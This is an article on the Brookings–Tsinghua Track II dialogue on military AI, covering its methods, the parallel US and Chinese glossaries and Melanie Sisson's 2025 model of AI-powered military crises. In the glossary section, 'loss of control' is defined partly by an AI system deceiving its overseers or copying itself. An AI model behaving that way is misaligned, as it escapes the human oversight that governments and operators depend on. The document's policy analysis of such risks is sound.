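# Melanie Sisson and the Brookings–Tsinghua Dialogue on AI and National Security

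## How the dialogue began and how it works, 2019–2024

Melanie W. Sisson is an American political scientist who studies deterrence, defense strategy and the use of armed force in international politics. She is a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington, and a member of the American team in unofficial talks with Chinese experts about artificial intelligence in national security. Brookings runs the talks with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The two institutions held the first round in October 2019, and *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports fourteen rounds by June 2026.

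Sisson came to the subject through defense analysis. According to her Brookings CV, she worked from 2005 to 2014 at the RAND Corporation, a research organization with a long history of military work, and earned a doctorate in political science from the University of Colorado in 2013. From 2018 to 2020 she directed the defense strategy program at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, where she also worked with the United Nations disarmament office on military uses of AI. She then spent about a year as vice president of analysis at Govini, which Brookings describes as an early-stage company in AI for national security, before moving to Brookings in 2021.

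The introduction to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the 2025 paper in which Sisson proposed a model of how military AI could set off a crisis between states, identifies her and her three respondents as members of the two delegations. Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, leads the American delegation. Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, helped to found the dialogue before Sisson arrived there. Neither her Brookings profile nor the 2025 paper gives the date she joined the delegation, so it is unclear which of the early rounds she attended, if any. The methods and agreements of those years were the group's work, and the first-hand accounts of them come from her colleagues and their Chinese counterparts.

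Diplomats call talks of this kind a Track II dialogue, in which experts and former officials meet without speaking for a government. Track I talks are official ones between governments. R. David Edelman, an MIT scholar and former US official who belongs to the American team, said on Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that Track II lets participants look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap. The governments keep "total deniability" and can take up an idea or drop it. Edelman added that officials seldom have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of each question.

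In practice, the dialogue has close ties to both governments. Xiao and Zhu (2024) write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the two institutes invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. (Xiao Qian is deputy director of CISS.) John Allen, a retired four-star Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side at first. The Chinese project lead at the fifth round, in October 2021, was Zhu Qichao, whom CISS listed as working at the National University of Defense Technology, a university of the Chinese armed forces. These connections help the experts' ideas reach both governments, but they also make it harder for outsiders to know whether a participant who agrees to something is expressing a personal view or one the government tolerates.

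### Why the founders wanted a channel

Meserole explained the original reasoning in January 2025 at a public webinar with members of both teams, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). He was worried about an arms race, in which states invest in a technology with military uses, their rivals respond by investing too, and each build-up justifies the next. In the worst case, two countries end up in a war that neither wanted. Around 2018, people feared this could happen with AI. AlphaGo had beaten the best human players at the board game Go, which many people had thought one of the hardest tasks for a machine, and there was talk of an AI arms race in both Washington and Beijing. The two governments trusted each other very little and communicated little, least of all about AI. Meserole and his colleagues thought a channel would at least let each side explain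 its intentions and how it expected the technology to develop.

They kept the talks to two countries because, on Meserole's account, the useful norms of nuclear nonproliferation took shape between two powers first and then spread. It therefore made sense to begin with the two largest investors in AI and hope that whatever they worked out would spread too. By 2025 he saw some evidence of this, though he did not say what it was. This hope is the more speculative half of the case for the talks, because a norm spreads only if the two governments adopt what their experts have agreed and other governments then follow. A private channel can reduce misreadings between Washington and Beijing even if no third country hears of it.

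People from Brookings proposed the dialogue in July 2019, after CISS organized a session on AI governance at the World Peace Forum, Tsinghua's annual security conference. Xiao recalled at the webinar that they asked Fu Ying, the chair of CISS and a former vice minister of foreign affairs, whether the two institutions could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place in Beijing on October 23, according to CISS (2020). There are other accounts of how the project began, and they could all be true. Xiao and Zhu credit Fu and Allen with initiating it, and the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, founder of the Minderoo Foundation, traced it to a conversation he had in the late 2010s with a senior leader whom he did not name.

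Minderoo and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank based in Los Angeles, paid for the dialogue. Berggruen's co-founder Nathan Gardels explained the institute's reasons in its magazine. In *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, he argued that conflict with China was unavoidable and cooperation necessary, so the practical way to proceed was "a partnership of rivals." Berggruen also took part in the project. When the teams presented their first findings in December 2020, CISS (2020) listed Nils Gilman, one of the institute's vice presidents, among the project members.

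The two sides describe the aim a little differently. Xiao said the Chinese team had hoped for a channel of communication and for mutual understanding and trust. She believed the project had produced these among the experts, although tension between the governments had limited its progress. Edelman does not count on trust between the governments and sees the talks as based on mutual interest, because both countries fear being drawn into a conflict by accident.

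### Working methods

The teams agreed at the outset to keep the dialogue quiet. Meserole explained that an informal, private setting takes pressure off the conversation and helps people trust each other sooner. Kahl and Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center, wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that discretion would also help the two governments gain the confidence to take up the subject directly.

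Information about the dialogue came out sooner than Meserole remembered when he spoke of a gap of a few years. *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (Huang, 2020), a CISS notice dated one day after the second round in February 2020, named the Chinese team and listed the topics. That December, fourteen months after the first round, Fu and Allen (2020) published a pair of essays on the substance of the talks, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. Fu spoke about the subject at a Tsinghua forum the next day, and Zheng reported the remarks in *China-US relations* for the *South China Morning Post*. By the fifth round, some participants were asking how to get more of the results to the public.

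After the opening round in Beijing, the teams met in person only in third countries. Meserole put less weight on the neutral ground than on the dinners and side conversations around the formal sessions, which he thought were "incredibly powerful" in building personal relationships. The pandemic moved the rounds online from October 2020, and Meserole believed that the teams managed the change because they had already met face to face. Xiao and Zhu say the two institutes kept up two rounds a year even when relations between the countries were at their lowest. But Xiao said that new sanctions made the talks harder, and Hass has described runs of meetings that seemed to achieve nothing, followed by sudden advances.

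Much of the early work was done in writing, with each side sending the other its views before a round. Allen listed the four questions they worked through. Should some targets or areas be off-limits to AI weapons? How could human oversight and the principle of proportionality prevent unintended escalation? What data may a military use to train such weapons, and should countries promise not to corrupt each other's data in ways that would make a system mistake civilians for soldiers? What part should the United States and China play in making international rules? The Chinese team proposed grading weapons on five levels of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated, which Fu thought would make it easier to define the human's role at each level.

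Meserole most valued the memos in which each side described how AI systems fail. He argued that if American planners believe their Chinese counterparts do not understand how machine-learning systems can go wrong, they will expect China to field unsafe systems early and will be tempted to skip their own safeguards to keep up. Chinese planners can reason the same way about the Americans. A memo that shows a sound grasp of the failures removes the basis for this reasoning, and Meserole said that it gave participants an answer to people at home who wanted to rush military AI into service. Allen's essay supports part of this account, reporting that both teams worried that machine-learning systems fail in unexpected and poorly understood ways, and that both wanted more testing and more research into AI whose decisions people can explain. But the memos could show only that a few dozen experts understood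 the danger, not whether the officers who decide when a weapon is ready also understood it and would hold back under pressure. Meserole cited no military program that slowed down as a result of the memos.

Scenarios gave the teams something more concrete to argue about. Xiao and Zhu explain that there were too few real cases of military AI to study, so the two sides invented cases involving lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, intelligent systems in space and in the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution in California, wrote many of the scenarios. She said at the webinar that she started with short hypotheticals, meant to draw people away from their talking points, and was surprised that participants could talk about nuclear use even in the first attempts. The two sides took turns writing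 scenarios. At the online round of October 2021, they worked through five sketches of how a confrontation involving autonomous systems might escalate.

Once the participants could meet in person, Schneider turned the sketches into games. She put Americans and Chinese on the same team and gave them a scenario in which an AI-enabled system's mistake threatened to escalate a conventional conflict. She made sure the text did not reveal whether the United States or China had caused the accident, so the players had no one to defend or accuse and could treat it as a danger to both countries.

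Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist on the Chinese team, concluded from the games that AI gives commanders better information faster but also adds uncertainties that can escalate a conflict. Lu also noted that almost everyone repeatedly stressed the need for a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve what the system does. Schneider also found the games useful because they exposed points on which the two sides disagreed or misread each other. She said the Americans and the Chinese proposed different scenarios, which revealed the dangers each took most seriously. She did not say what the differences were, and they would be more useful to know than the agreement on human control.

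Leaving the responsible country unnamed also limited what the games could show. Xiao warned in 2026 that governments may find it hard to tell a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack, and that this doubt could itself be destabilizing. Players who know the event was an accident never face that doubt. As Schneider describes them, the games could therefore show that Americans and Chinese want the same thing once an accident is acknowledged, but much less about whether either government would believe the other's claim that one had occurred.

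The teams argued over wording throughout and eventually set up a working group on terms, which produced two parallel glossaries. A second working group took over the scenarios. According to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), its task was to develop rules for using AI weapons, based on simulated cases, and procedures for controlling a crisis.

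### What the teams had agreed by April 2024

In April 2024, after nine rounds and shortly before the two governments opened official talks, Kahl and Hass made public what the experts had agreed. The experts held that the use of AI weapons should comply with international law, particularly the principles of distinction (an attacker must tell military targets from civilians) and proportionality (the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive for the military gain). They also agreed that such weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", and that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons and bear responsibility for it.

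Allen had reported the points on law and oversight in nearly the same words in December 2020, after only three rounds. Apart from the work on terms, the nuclear point is the only new principle on the public record from the next six rounds.

These are very general statements. Both countries already accept the law of armed conflict, so agreeing that it covers AI weapons means only that those weapons get no exemption. The principle does not specify how a machine should judge whether harm to civilians is excessive, and Fu doubted that AI systems could make that judgment at all. Accepting the word "appropriate" required no change in American policy, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Brookings (2024) quotes in its glossary, already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither text defines how much is enough. The nuclear principle is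 more specific, since it identifies one decision and who must make it, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed it that November. Even so, a country could comply with it fully while using an AI system to interpret the warning data on which its leaders would decide.

All of this comes only from participants. The American and Chinese accounts match on law and human oversight, because CISS reported the same two points after the third round. In April 2024 they did not yet match on nuclear weapons. In its interim report, published the same week as Kahl and Hass's article, CISS listed shared concerns about unpredictable systems, biased algorithms and misuse by terrorists, but mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor the law of armed conflict. Later that month Xiao and Zhu wrote that both sides had stressed the role of humans in managing a crisis, but they did not mention a nuclear agreement either. Of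 the accounts the two institutes published that month, only the American one mentioned the agreement, though the Chinese experts may have preferred to leave such a sensitive point out of print.

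## The two glossaries of AI terms, 2024–2026

The teams worked on definitions because they often could not tell exactly what the other side meant. Kahl told the Brookings webinar in January 2025 that participants noticed early on that they had no shared definitions of key AI terms. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds Seminar on AI and International Security* (2021) describes a September 2021 seminar where Chinese experts discussed the same difficulty. Scholars disagreed about where "semi-autonomous" ends and "fully autonomous" begins, and countries differed in their technical understanding, as UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons had shown.

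At the same seminar, Li Chijiang, secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, recommended building on an earlier dialogue about nuclear terms. Xiao Qian also cited that precedent at the webinar, noting that the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) published a glossary in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion. Xiao reasoned that if they could agree on such a sensitive subject, China and the United States could do the same for AI.

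The nuclear glossary also began with unofficial experts. Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009) describes how American and Chinese specialists spent two years on a common list of about 1,000 terms. One of the hardest was "assassin's mace", a Chinese expression for a weapon that lets a weaker side defeat a stronger one. The National Academies sponsored the American half of the work and credit it with leading to the governments' own glossary. China led the official talks, which were expected to begin that summer, according to Taipei Times' *China set to lead key talks on nuclear terms glossary* (2012). Some people thought the project was a distraction, according to The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016), but Rose Gottemoeller, then the senior US arms control official, considered it necessary. The governments finished a first edition in 2015, about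 seven years after the experts' list. China submitted the 2022 edition to a treaty conference in a working paper from the five powers, or P5 (2021).

### From a joint glossary to parallel ones

The teams founded their terminology working group at the seventh round of the dialogue. It held its first meeting by video on August 10, 2023, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the First Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023) reports that in September the experts discussed 25 "overlapping entries" and planned to release a single joint glossary.

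In its interim report of April 2024, CISS counted 64 terms proposed by the Chinese experts and 42 by the Americans, with 25 "achieving joint interpretation". This sounds like 25 agreed definitions, but the September notice suggests that the 25 were simply the terms on both lists. In that case 39 Chinese proposals and 17 American ones had no counterpart. (CISS dates the count to February 2023, six months before the working group first met, which is probably a slip for 2024.)

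By the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, the teams no longer planned a joint text. They discussed six terms, covering weapons systems in general, unmanned systems, autonomous weapons, autonomy and automation, lethality, and human-machine interaction. Kahl and Hass wrote for Brookings that the experts compared definitions their governments' agencies had already published rather than looking for a "lowest common denominator". Neither institute has explained the change in detail. One likely reason is that both teams wanted to stay close to official language, and a merged definition would have had to depart from at least one government's wording or be vague enough to fit both.

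Brookings published the American glossary on August 30, 2024. The Chinese glossary, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), has 26 numbered entries. It also lists the 14 members of the Chinese working group, including two professors from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels.

The teams then moved from weapons to risks. At the twelfth round, in Munich on February 13 and 14, 2025, they proposed 20 risk-related terms and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine entries to the American glossary on March 15, and CISS released its own a week later. The most recent addition is "loss of control". The Chinese entry makes up all of Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025),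 by Li Qiang, a specialist in military law. Tsinghua CISS posted it on January 20, 2026, the same day Brookings added one more term.

People often describe the two glossaries as one document. Forrest, the dialogue's funder, spoke at the webinar of a "common glossary", and Xu (2025) called it a "shared glossary" in the *China Daily* article *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*. Forrest also traced the Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons to the glossary's publication. This is doubtful because Kahl and Hass had announced the experts' agreement on the nuclear point in April 2024, more than four months before the American glossary came out.

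### How the definitions differ

The wording may matter more now that the two governments have agreed to hold official talks on AI. Xiao and colleagues date that agreement to the leaders' meeting in Beijing in May 2026. Negotiators who use the same English words could easily have different ideas of what they had promised.

The two glossaries differ most clearly on autonomous weapons. The American experts copied the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it. The Chinese experts relied on a working paper that their government submitted to the UN talks in 2022, which proposes banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five characteristics: it is lethal, it carries out its whole mission without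 human intervention, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of circumstances or target, and it learns in ways people cannot predict.

A drone that picks out and attacks a tank while an operator can call it back at any time is an autonomous weapon by the American definition. By the Chinese definition it is not an unacceptable one, because the operator can stop it. China could therefore support a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons and keep building the drone, while an American using the Pentagon's definition might think China had offered to give up a whole class of weapons. Such a ban would restrict either side very little, since few commanders want a weapon that they cannot stop and that kills indiscriminately. Weapons that fall between the two Chinese categories are harder to deal with. For example, a missile that nobody can recall but that attacks only radar stations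 lacks some of the five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, yet it is not acceptable either, because acceptable weapons must allow human intervention at any time.

The Chinese glossary defines "meaningful human control" more strictly than the American one. The Chinese experts noted that scholars use the phrase but that it is not an official military term. In their reading, a human confirms what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes. The American experts took their definition from a 2015 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. It requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions and know enough to be sure that the attack is lawful, that the weapon be properly designed and tested, and that the operators be properly trained. It does not specify when the operator must decide. An operator who sends a drone into an area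 that holds only enemy tanks might satisfy the American definition at launch, whereas the Chinese reading would require someone to confirm the particular tank. If both governments promised meaningful human control, the United States could consider the drone compliant and China could call it a violation. American negotiators would also want to ask which standard Beijing applies to its own weapons, since a weapon can be "acceptable" in the Chinese glossary if a human is merely able to intervene.

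Smaller differences could also cause trouble. The Chinese experts' definition of controllability includes the power to suspend or terminate a system. The American experts define controllability as the ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output. They cover switching a system off under a separate term, governability. The Chinese entry on transparency adds that transparency "shall not be harmful to national interests". A Chinese promise of transparency would come with an exception that the American definition lacks.

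Chinese literature had no established definition of loss of control for AI, so Li had to write one almost from nothing. Under Li's definition, loss of control occurs when a system fails to operate in line with the objectives humans intended, or when humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The American definition covers only cases in which humans cannot direct or oversee the system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. If a surveillance drone flies toward the wrong coordinates while its operator can still turn it around, this is a loss of control under Li's definition but not under the American one. If the two governments had agreed to notify each other of any loss of control over a military system, China might expect a call about the drone and take American silence as concealment. Li also included a kind of misuse that the American entry does not, in which terrorists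 use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

Li then suggested applying to AI systems, by analogy, two tests that international lawyers use to decide when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it pays for or equips the group and also helps to organize, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the acts in question. Li did not choose between the tests, though the choice could decide who is responsible for an accident. If an autonomous gun on a warship fired without an order, the state that deployed it would probably have had overall control of the gun, but it could deny effective control because nobody had ordered that shot.

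### Twenty percent of a population

The American experts used numerical thresholds to define two of their terms. They call a risk catastrophic if the event would permanently harm at least 20% of a country's people or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. They call a risk existential if the event would meet the same thresholds for the whole world.

The 20% population threshold is 68 million people in the United States, which has a population of about 340 million, 280 million in China, which has 1.4 billion, and about 1.7 billion in a world of 8.3 billion. An event that permanently harmed every American would be catastrophic but would affect only 4% of humanity, far below the existential threshold. If it also harmed everyone in China, the total would be 21%, just above the threshold.

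The infrastructure threshold is much easier to meet, because the damage need not last. A cyberattack that shut down half of a country's infrastructure for one day would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. A government's agreement to cooperate against "catastrophic" AI risks on these terms would cover anything from a severe blackout to permanent harm to tens of millions of people.

The footnote to both definitions cites *How Much Is Enough?*, a book about American defense planning in the 1960s by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book, defense officials had decided that American nuclear forces should be able to destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, which they called "assured destruction". The office estimated that retaliation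 with 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 15% of the population and destroy 59% of industry. With 200 warheads, the figures would rise to 21% and 72%, and beyond that each additional warhead would achieve less for its cost.

These percentages helped the Pentagon decide how many weapons to buy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* attributes them to "arbitrary assumptions" that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and his staff made when they wanted a ceiling on the nuclear force. They were a judgment about how much damage the United States should be able to threaten, not an estimate of how much a society can survive. The American experts gave no reason for using the threshold for AI. They also changed what the numbers measure, replacing deaths with permanent harm and industry with infrastructure or livable environment.

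A numerical threshold is an especially odd fit for existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the term into wide use, meant the extinction of humanity or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. An event that harmed 1.7 billion people would be worse than any war in history, but 6.6 billion people would remain unharmed and could rebuild. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) had already criticized the debate over how to define and distinguish severe AI hazards as confusing. A number gives negotiators something they can check, but a Chinese official who knows the term "existential risk" from the wider debate about AI will probably think of extinction and misunderstand an American using the glossary.

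### A crisis that is "out of control"

One of the newer American entries, "out of control AI-powered military crisis", describes two situations. In one, the design or failure of a military system containing AI sets off "a technological chain reaction" that governments cannot stop quickly, or at all. In the other, a government uses such a system, intentionally or not, and governments then have "low confidence" that they can tell which of their own actions will escalate the conflict or whether the other side is escalating on purpose. "Out of control" describes the crisis. The AI may have worked exactly as its designers intended, so an agreement limited to loss of control over AI systems would not cover many of these crises.

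The entry closely resembles the model Sisson published later in 2025, which uses the same term and also separates a system's failure from its use. Sisson may have drafted the entry, or her model may have developed an idea the group worked out together. Brookings credits the glossary to the American experts jointly, so the resemblance alone is not enough to determine who wrote the entry.

### What the differences are worth

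Dong Ting, who joined the dialogue through the terminology group in September 2023, thinks the differences are useful in themselves. Dong said at the webinar that comparing definitions let the experts map where their perceptions of risk diverged, and that the aim was "understanding why we define things differently", as Xu reported it. The entries on autonomous weapons partly support this view, because comparing them can alert both governments to a misunderstanding that a single vague definition would have hidden. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) similarly warns that the phrase "AI safety" has led some Western researchers to believe that Chinese views are converging with their own.

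The glossaries mostly record how the definitions differ and seldom explain why. Anyone could have found the Pentagon directive and the Chinese working paper without attending a meeting. The experts' comments, such as the Chinese remark that meaningful human control is not an official term, are more informative, but there are few of them. The reasons behind a difference are also easy to get wrong. When asked at the webinar why the Chinese team was more skeptical about artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities), Dong cited different philosophical traditions and the shorter time horizons of Chinese investors. Xiao then said that Chinese scientists were themselves fiercely divided on the question, which suggests that a national tradition is a weak explanation.

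Definitions can also be tactical. In the September 2025 article *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) argued that countries and companies promote accounts of AI risk that suit their own interests, but that this contest is a necessary way to learn about an uncertain technology. In the English text that Tsinghua CISS republished, Dong wrote that the American emphasis on "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents American technology companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. If Dong is right, a difference between the glossaries may reflect what a country wants from a negotiation as much as what it fears.

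Neither glossary binds a government. The American experts wrote that "in no case" were their definitions official or authoritative and that official policy would supersede them, and the Chinese experts called their 2024 text interim findings. Their unofficial status matters little for autonomous weapons, where both teams quoted positions their governments already held, but much more for the risk terms that the experts had to define largely for themselves. The Chinese entry for loss of control, for example, is Li's synthesis, so a diplomat would still have to ask the Chinese government whether it agreed.

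## Sisson's model of an AI-powered military crisis, 2025

The two governments would still have to decide which dangers to deal with first even if they agreed on every definition. Sisson addressed that problem in the opening essay of *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which Brookings published with replies from Colin Kahl, Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS. The exchange dates from the second half of 2025. Xiao's reply refers to the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration released that July, and CISS had posted the reply on its website by November 18.

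Sisson aimed to protect civilians. She was most concerned that military AI might harm whole societies or endanger human survival, and she thought the United States and China had a special responsibility to prevent this because they lead the world in developing and spreading the technology. She distinguished between a governance regime, a set of measures meant to make an AI-powered military crisis less likely, and a preparedness regime, meant to limit the harm if one happens anyway. If the danger were an AI-enabled cyberattack on a power grid, for example, a promise not to attack grids would be governance and backup generators for hospitals would be preparedness.

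The rest of the essay is about governance, which is a pity because preparedness requires much less cooperation from a rival. Either country can buy generators without getting the other's consent or inspecting the other's systems.

### From initiation to response

Sisson defines an AI-powered military crisis as an interaction between states that passes through four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. It begins when a military system containing AI fails, or when a government uses such a system in a dangerous or provocative way, whether or not it realizes the danger. The system then acts, the action causes harm, and the harmed state responds.

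She lists three types of technical failure. The first is errors that engineers can identify, such as a vision model mistaking fishing boats for missile boats because its training data included too few of them. The second is errors that are hard to identify, including the "black-box problem", in which nobody can work out why a model produced its output, and "malicious AI". She does not define "malicious AI", which could mean a model that pursues harmful goals or one that an enemy has sabotaged. The third is natural interference with a signal. Something similar happened without AI in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missiles.

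The four types of government use combine two distinctions. The first is whether the use is intentional or is instead accidental or unauthorized. The second is whether the AI system disrupts its target's function, for example by corrupting its data or flooding it with traffic, or destroys that function by cyber or physical means. A navy that orders an AI system to jam a rival's satellite link is engaging in intentional disruption. If a cyber unit releases an AI tool without orders and the tool wrecks a port's control computers, that is unauthorized destruction.

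The harmed state sees only what the system did, and may have to respond before it knows the cause. It may try to limit the damage at home, fight the military it holds responsible, or retaliate. If it responds with AI-enabled systems, those can also fail or provoke a reaction, starting another crisis.

In a hypothetical example, a patrol drone from country A mistakes a ferry from country B for a warship and sinks it. The drone's error is the initiation, the attack is the action, and the passengers' deaths are the effect. B responds by using an AI-controlled jammer against A's other drones, but the jammer also cuts A's link to an early-warning satellite. A must now decide whether B is blinding it before a major attack. This second crisis began with a government's use of AI, although B did not intend to disrupt the satellite link.

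Dividing the crisis into phases makes it easier to see where an agreement could help. Better testing might have saved the ferry. After it sank, a prior promise not to interfere with early-warning satellites might have led B to check what its jammer would affect. Sisson therefore wanted governance to cover both initiation and response, and a proposal that deals only with faulty software would leave out the response.

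### Three ways to decide what to govern first

Sisson argued that governance measures will be durable and effective only if both countries accept the method used to choose them. She offered three methods and admitted a weakness in each.

The most familiar approach is to rank dangers by risk, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the seriousness of its effects. However, there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered military crisis, or even of a broad category of them. Governments could instead count the foreseeable scenarios in which each category of system might cause a crisis. This would give each category a relative weight, but the weights would be incomplete because some scenarios are impossible to foresee. Governments could also start with the systems closest to military use, but this requires predictions about the pace of development, which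 soon go out of date.

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. Probability is the chance that a system will set off a crisis in a given year, and seriousness is on an arbitrary scale.

| System | Probability | Seriousness | Risk | Foreseeable scenarios | Years from use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance tool | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 12 | 1 |
| Cyber weapon | 0.05 | 6 | 0.30 | 20 | 2 |
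| AI in nuclear command | 0.005 | 100 | 0.50 | 4 | 8 |

Each method ranks a different system first. Nuclear command has the highest risk, the cyber weapon has the most scenarios, and the surveillance tool is closest to use. Two governments could therefore accept every number in the table and still disagree about which system to start with.

They would be unlikely to accept every number. If the probability for nuclear command were 0.001 instead of 0.005, its risk would fall from 0.50 to 0.10 and it would drop from first place to last. It would lose first place at any probability below 0.003. Experience could not soon show which figure is right, because the chance of a century without such a crisis is about 61% if the yearly probability is 0.005 and about 90% if it is 0.001. Sisson's admission about probability therefore damages the risk method more than her brief mention of it suggests, because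 the method is least reliable for rare disasters, which she most wanted to prevent.

The lack of data also affects what governments can negotiate. At a Brookings event in October 2026, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he replied "The short answer is no", citing the missing data and the two countries' different perceptions of risk. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

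Counting scenarios avoids the need for probabilities, but the count depends on how finely people divide the cases. A drone collision in the Taiwan Strait and another in the South China Sea could be one scenario or two. Experts will also tend to come up with more scenarios for systems they have studied for years than for new ones. Ranking systems by how close they are to use gives the same rank to every system already in use. Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, wrote in the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues that both countries have already built AI widely into their weapons and support systems.

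Sisson also lets governments rank by expected harm to civilians under any of the methods, ignore severity, or combine several criteria. In the example, multiplying the number of scenarios by seriousness gives 24 for the surveillance tool, 120 for the cyber weapon and 400 for nuclear command, which moves from last place to first. But the seriousness scores are judgments too. Someone who scored a nuclear-command crisis at 30 instead of 100 would rank it last on risk even at the original probability.

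Sisson concluded that there is no basis for thinking any one method will work better than another, but that policymakers must not use this uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. The conclusion is honest, but it gives negotiators no reason to choose one method over another. A government that leads in cyber weapons could favor ranking by closeness to use, while its rival could favor counting scenarios, and each could defend its choice as analytical.

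Agreement on a method probably does not have to come first, either. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024, a year before the essay appeared, and there is no sign that anyone had first ranked the alternatives. The severity of a nuclear war was probably reason enough to agree. Sisson could reply that a single statement is not a durable regime, and that severity is a poorer guide when the stakes are less obvious.

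### The replies and Sisson's defense

Sisson answered her three colleagues together. She agreed that the model leaves out technical detail and the political setting. She said she wrote it because most discussion of military AI is either too technical for decision-makers to use or too abstract to yield general principles. The model is "deductive," meaning that it starts from general categories instead of collecting real or imagined incidents and looking for patterns. It is meant "not to prove or to predict" but to help people from both countries who want to prepare for cooperation. Her reply answers some objections better than others.

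Kahl called the framework useful but pointed out that agreeing on priorities does not make them enforceable. Research on past arms control suggests that states find it especially hard to limit a technology when they cannot tell its military uses from its civilian ones. In his reply to Sisson, Kahl described a "double-distinguishability problem" with AI. Software that could serve as a cyber weapon is likely to be in both civilian and military networks, and an observer can hardly tell which military drones or satellites contain AI. Inspections close enough to find out might expose a country's weaknesses or help the other side spy on it.

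Sisson's defense does not address this. A model can be useful without making predictions, but if nobody can monitor the danger it ranks first, negotiators who follow the ranking may focus on the area where they are least likely to succeed. In the invented example, counting scenarios puts the cyber weapon first, and Kahl uses cyber tools to illustrate software that is hard to classify. Sisson's methods would be more practical if they included ease of verification as another criterion, which the model allows. Kahl's objection also applies mainly to limits on what a country may own. A country can promise to report accidents without anyone having to inspect its software, and most of the measures Kahl suggested are closer to this type.

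Sun's criticisms were more technical. Sisson had separated errors that people can identify from errors they cannot, and Sun asked how a military would tell them apart in practice. Sun suggested detailed error logs and regular reports on cases where a system's decisions differed sharply from its operators' expectations, such as a missile defense system failing to recognize an incoming threat. Sun also noted that the same missiles, bombers and satellite links often serve both nuclear and conventional missions, so a state watching the action phase may be unable to tell which kind of attack it is facing. The model leaves out this difficulty.

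Sisson's defense works well against most of this criticism. A framework for organizing a conversation between experts does not need an error-logging system, and specialists can add one later.

It works less well against Sun's point about human control. Sun distinguished systems in which a person must approve each action, systems that a person supervises and can stop, and systems with neither safeguard. Sun would require one of the first two for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations, but would let some surveillance and supply systems become more independent. Sun also warned that a person nominally in charge often does little more than give formal approval.

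Sisson's model classifies a crisis by whether it began with a technical failure or a government's use of the system, but a crisis can begin with both. Suppose an AI system labels an airliner as a bomber, and an officer with ten seconds to decide approves the attack. Better software would address the system's mistake, while more time and the authority to refuse would help the officer. The model needs a new category for cases where a person acts on a system's error, because adding detail to the existing categories would not solve the problem.

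Sun also proposed a hybrid ranking that would give priority to mature systems while experts monitor newer ones that might suddenly come into use. In the example, this would put the surveillance tool and the cyber weapon first and leave nuclear command on a watch list for years. Sun had asked for strict human control of nuclear command, so clearly did not want to neglect it. The hybrid therefore needs an exception for extreme harm, which makes severity a criterion again. Sisson's model allows such combinations, so Sun's proposal is better understood as a use of the model than as an objection to it.

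Xiao's objection was political. She drew on the security dilemma, an idea the American political scientist John Herz proposed in 1950. When states have no authority above them and cannot be sure of each other's intentions, one state's steps to protect itself make the others feel less safe. They respond in kind, and all end up less secure. Xiao saw this pattern in American export controls and talk of "winning the AI race", which Washington justifies as national security and Beijing regards as containment. She considered rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward."

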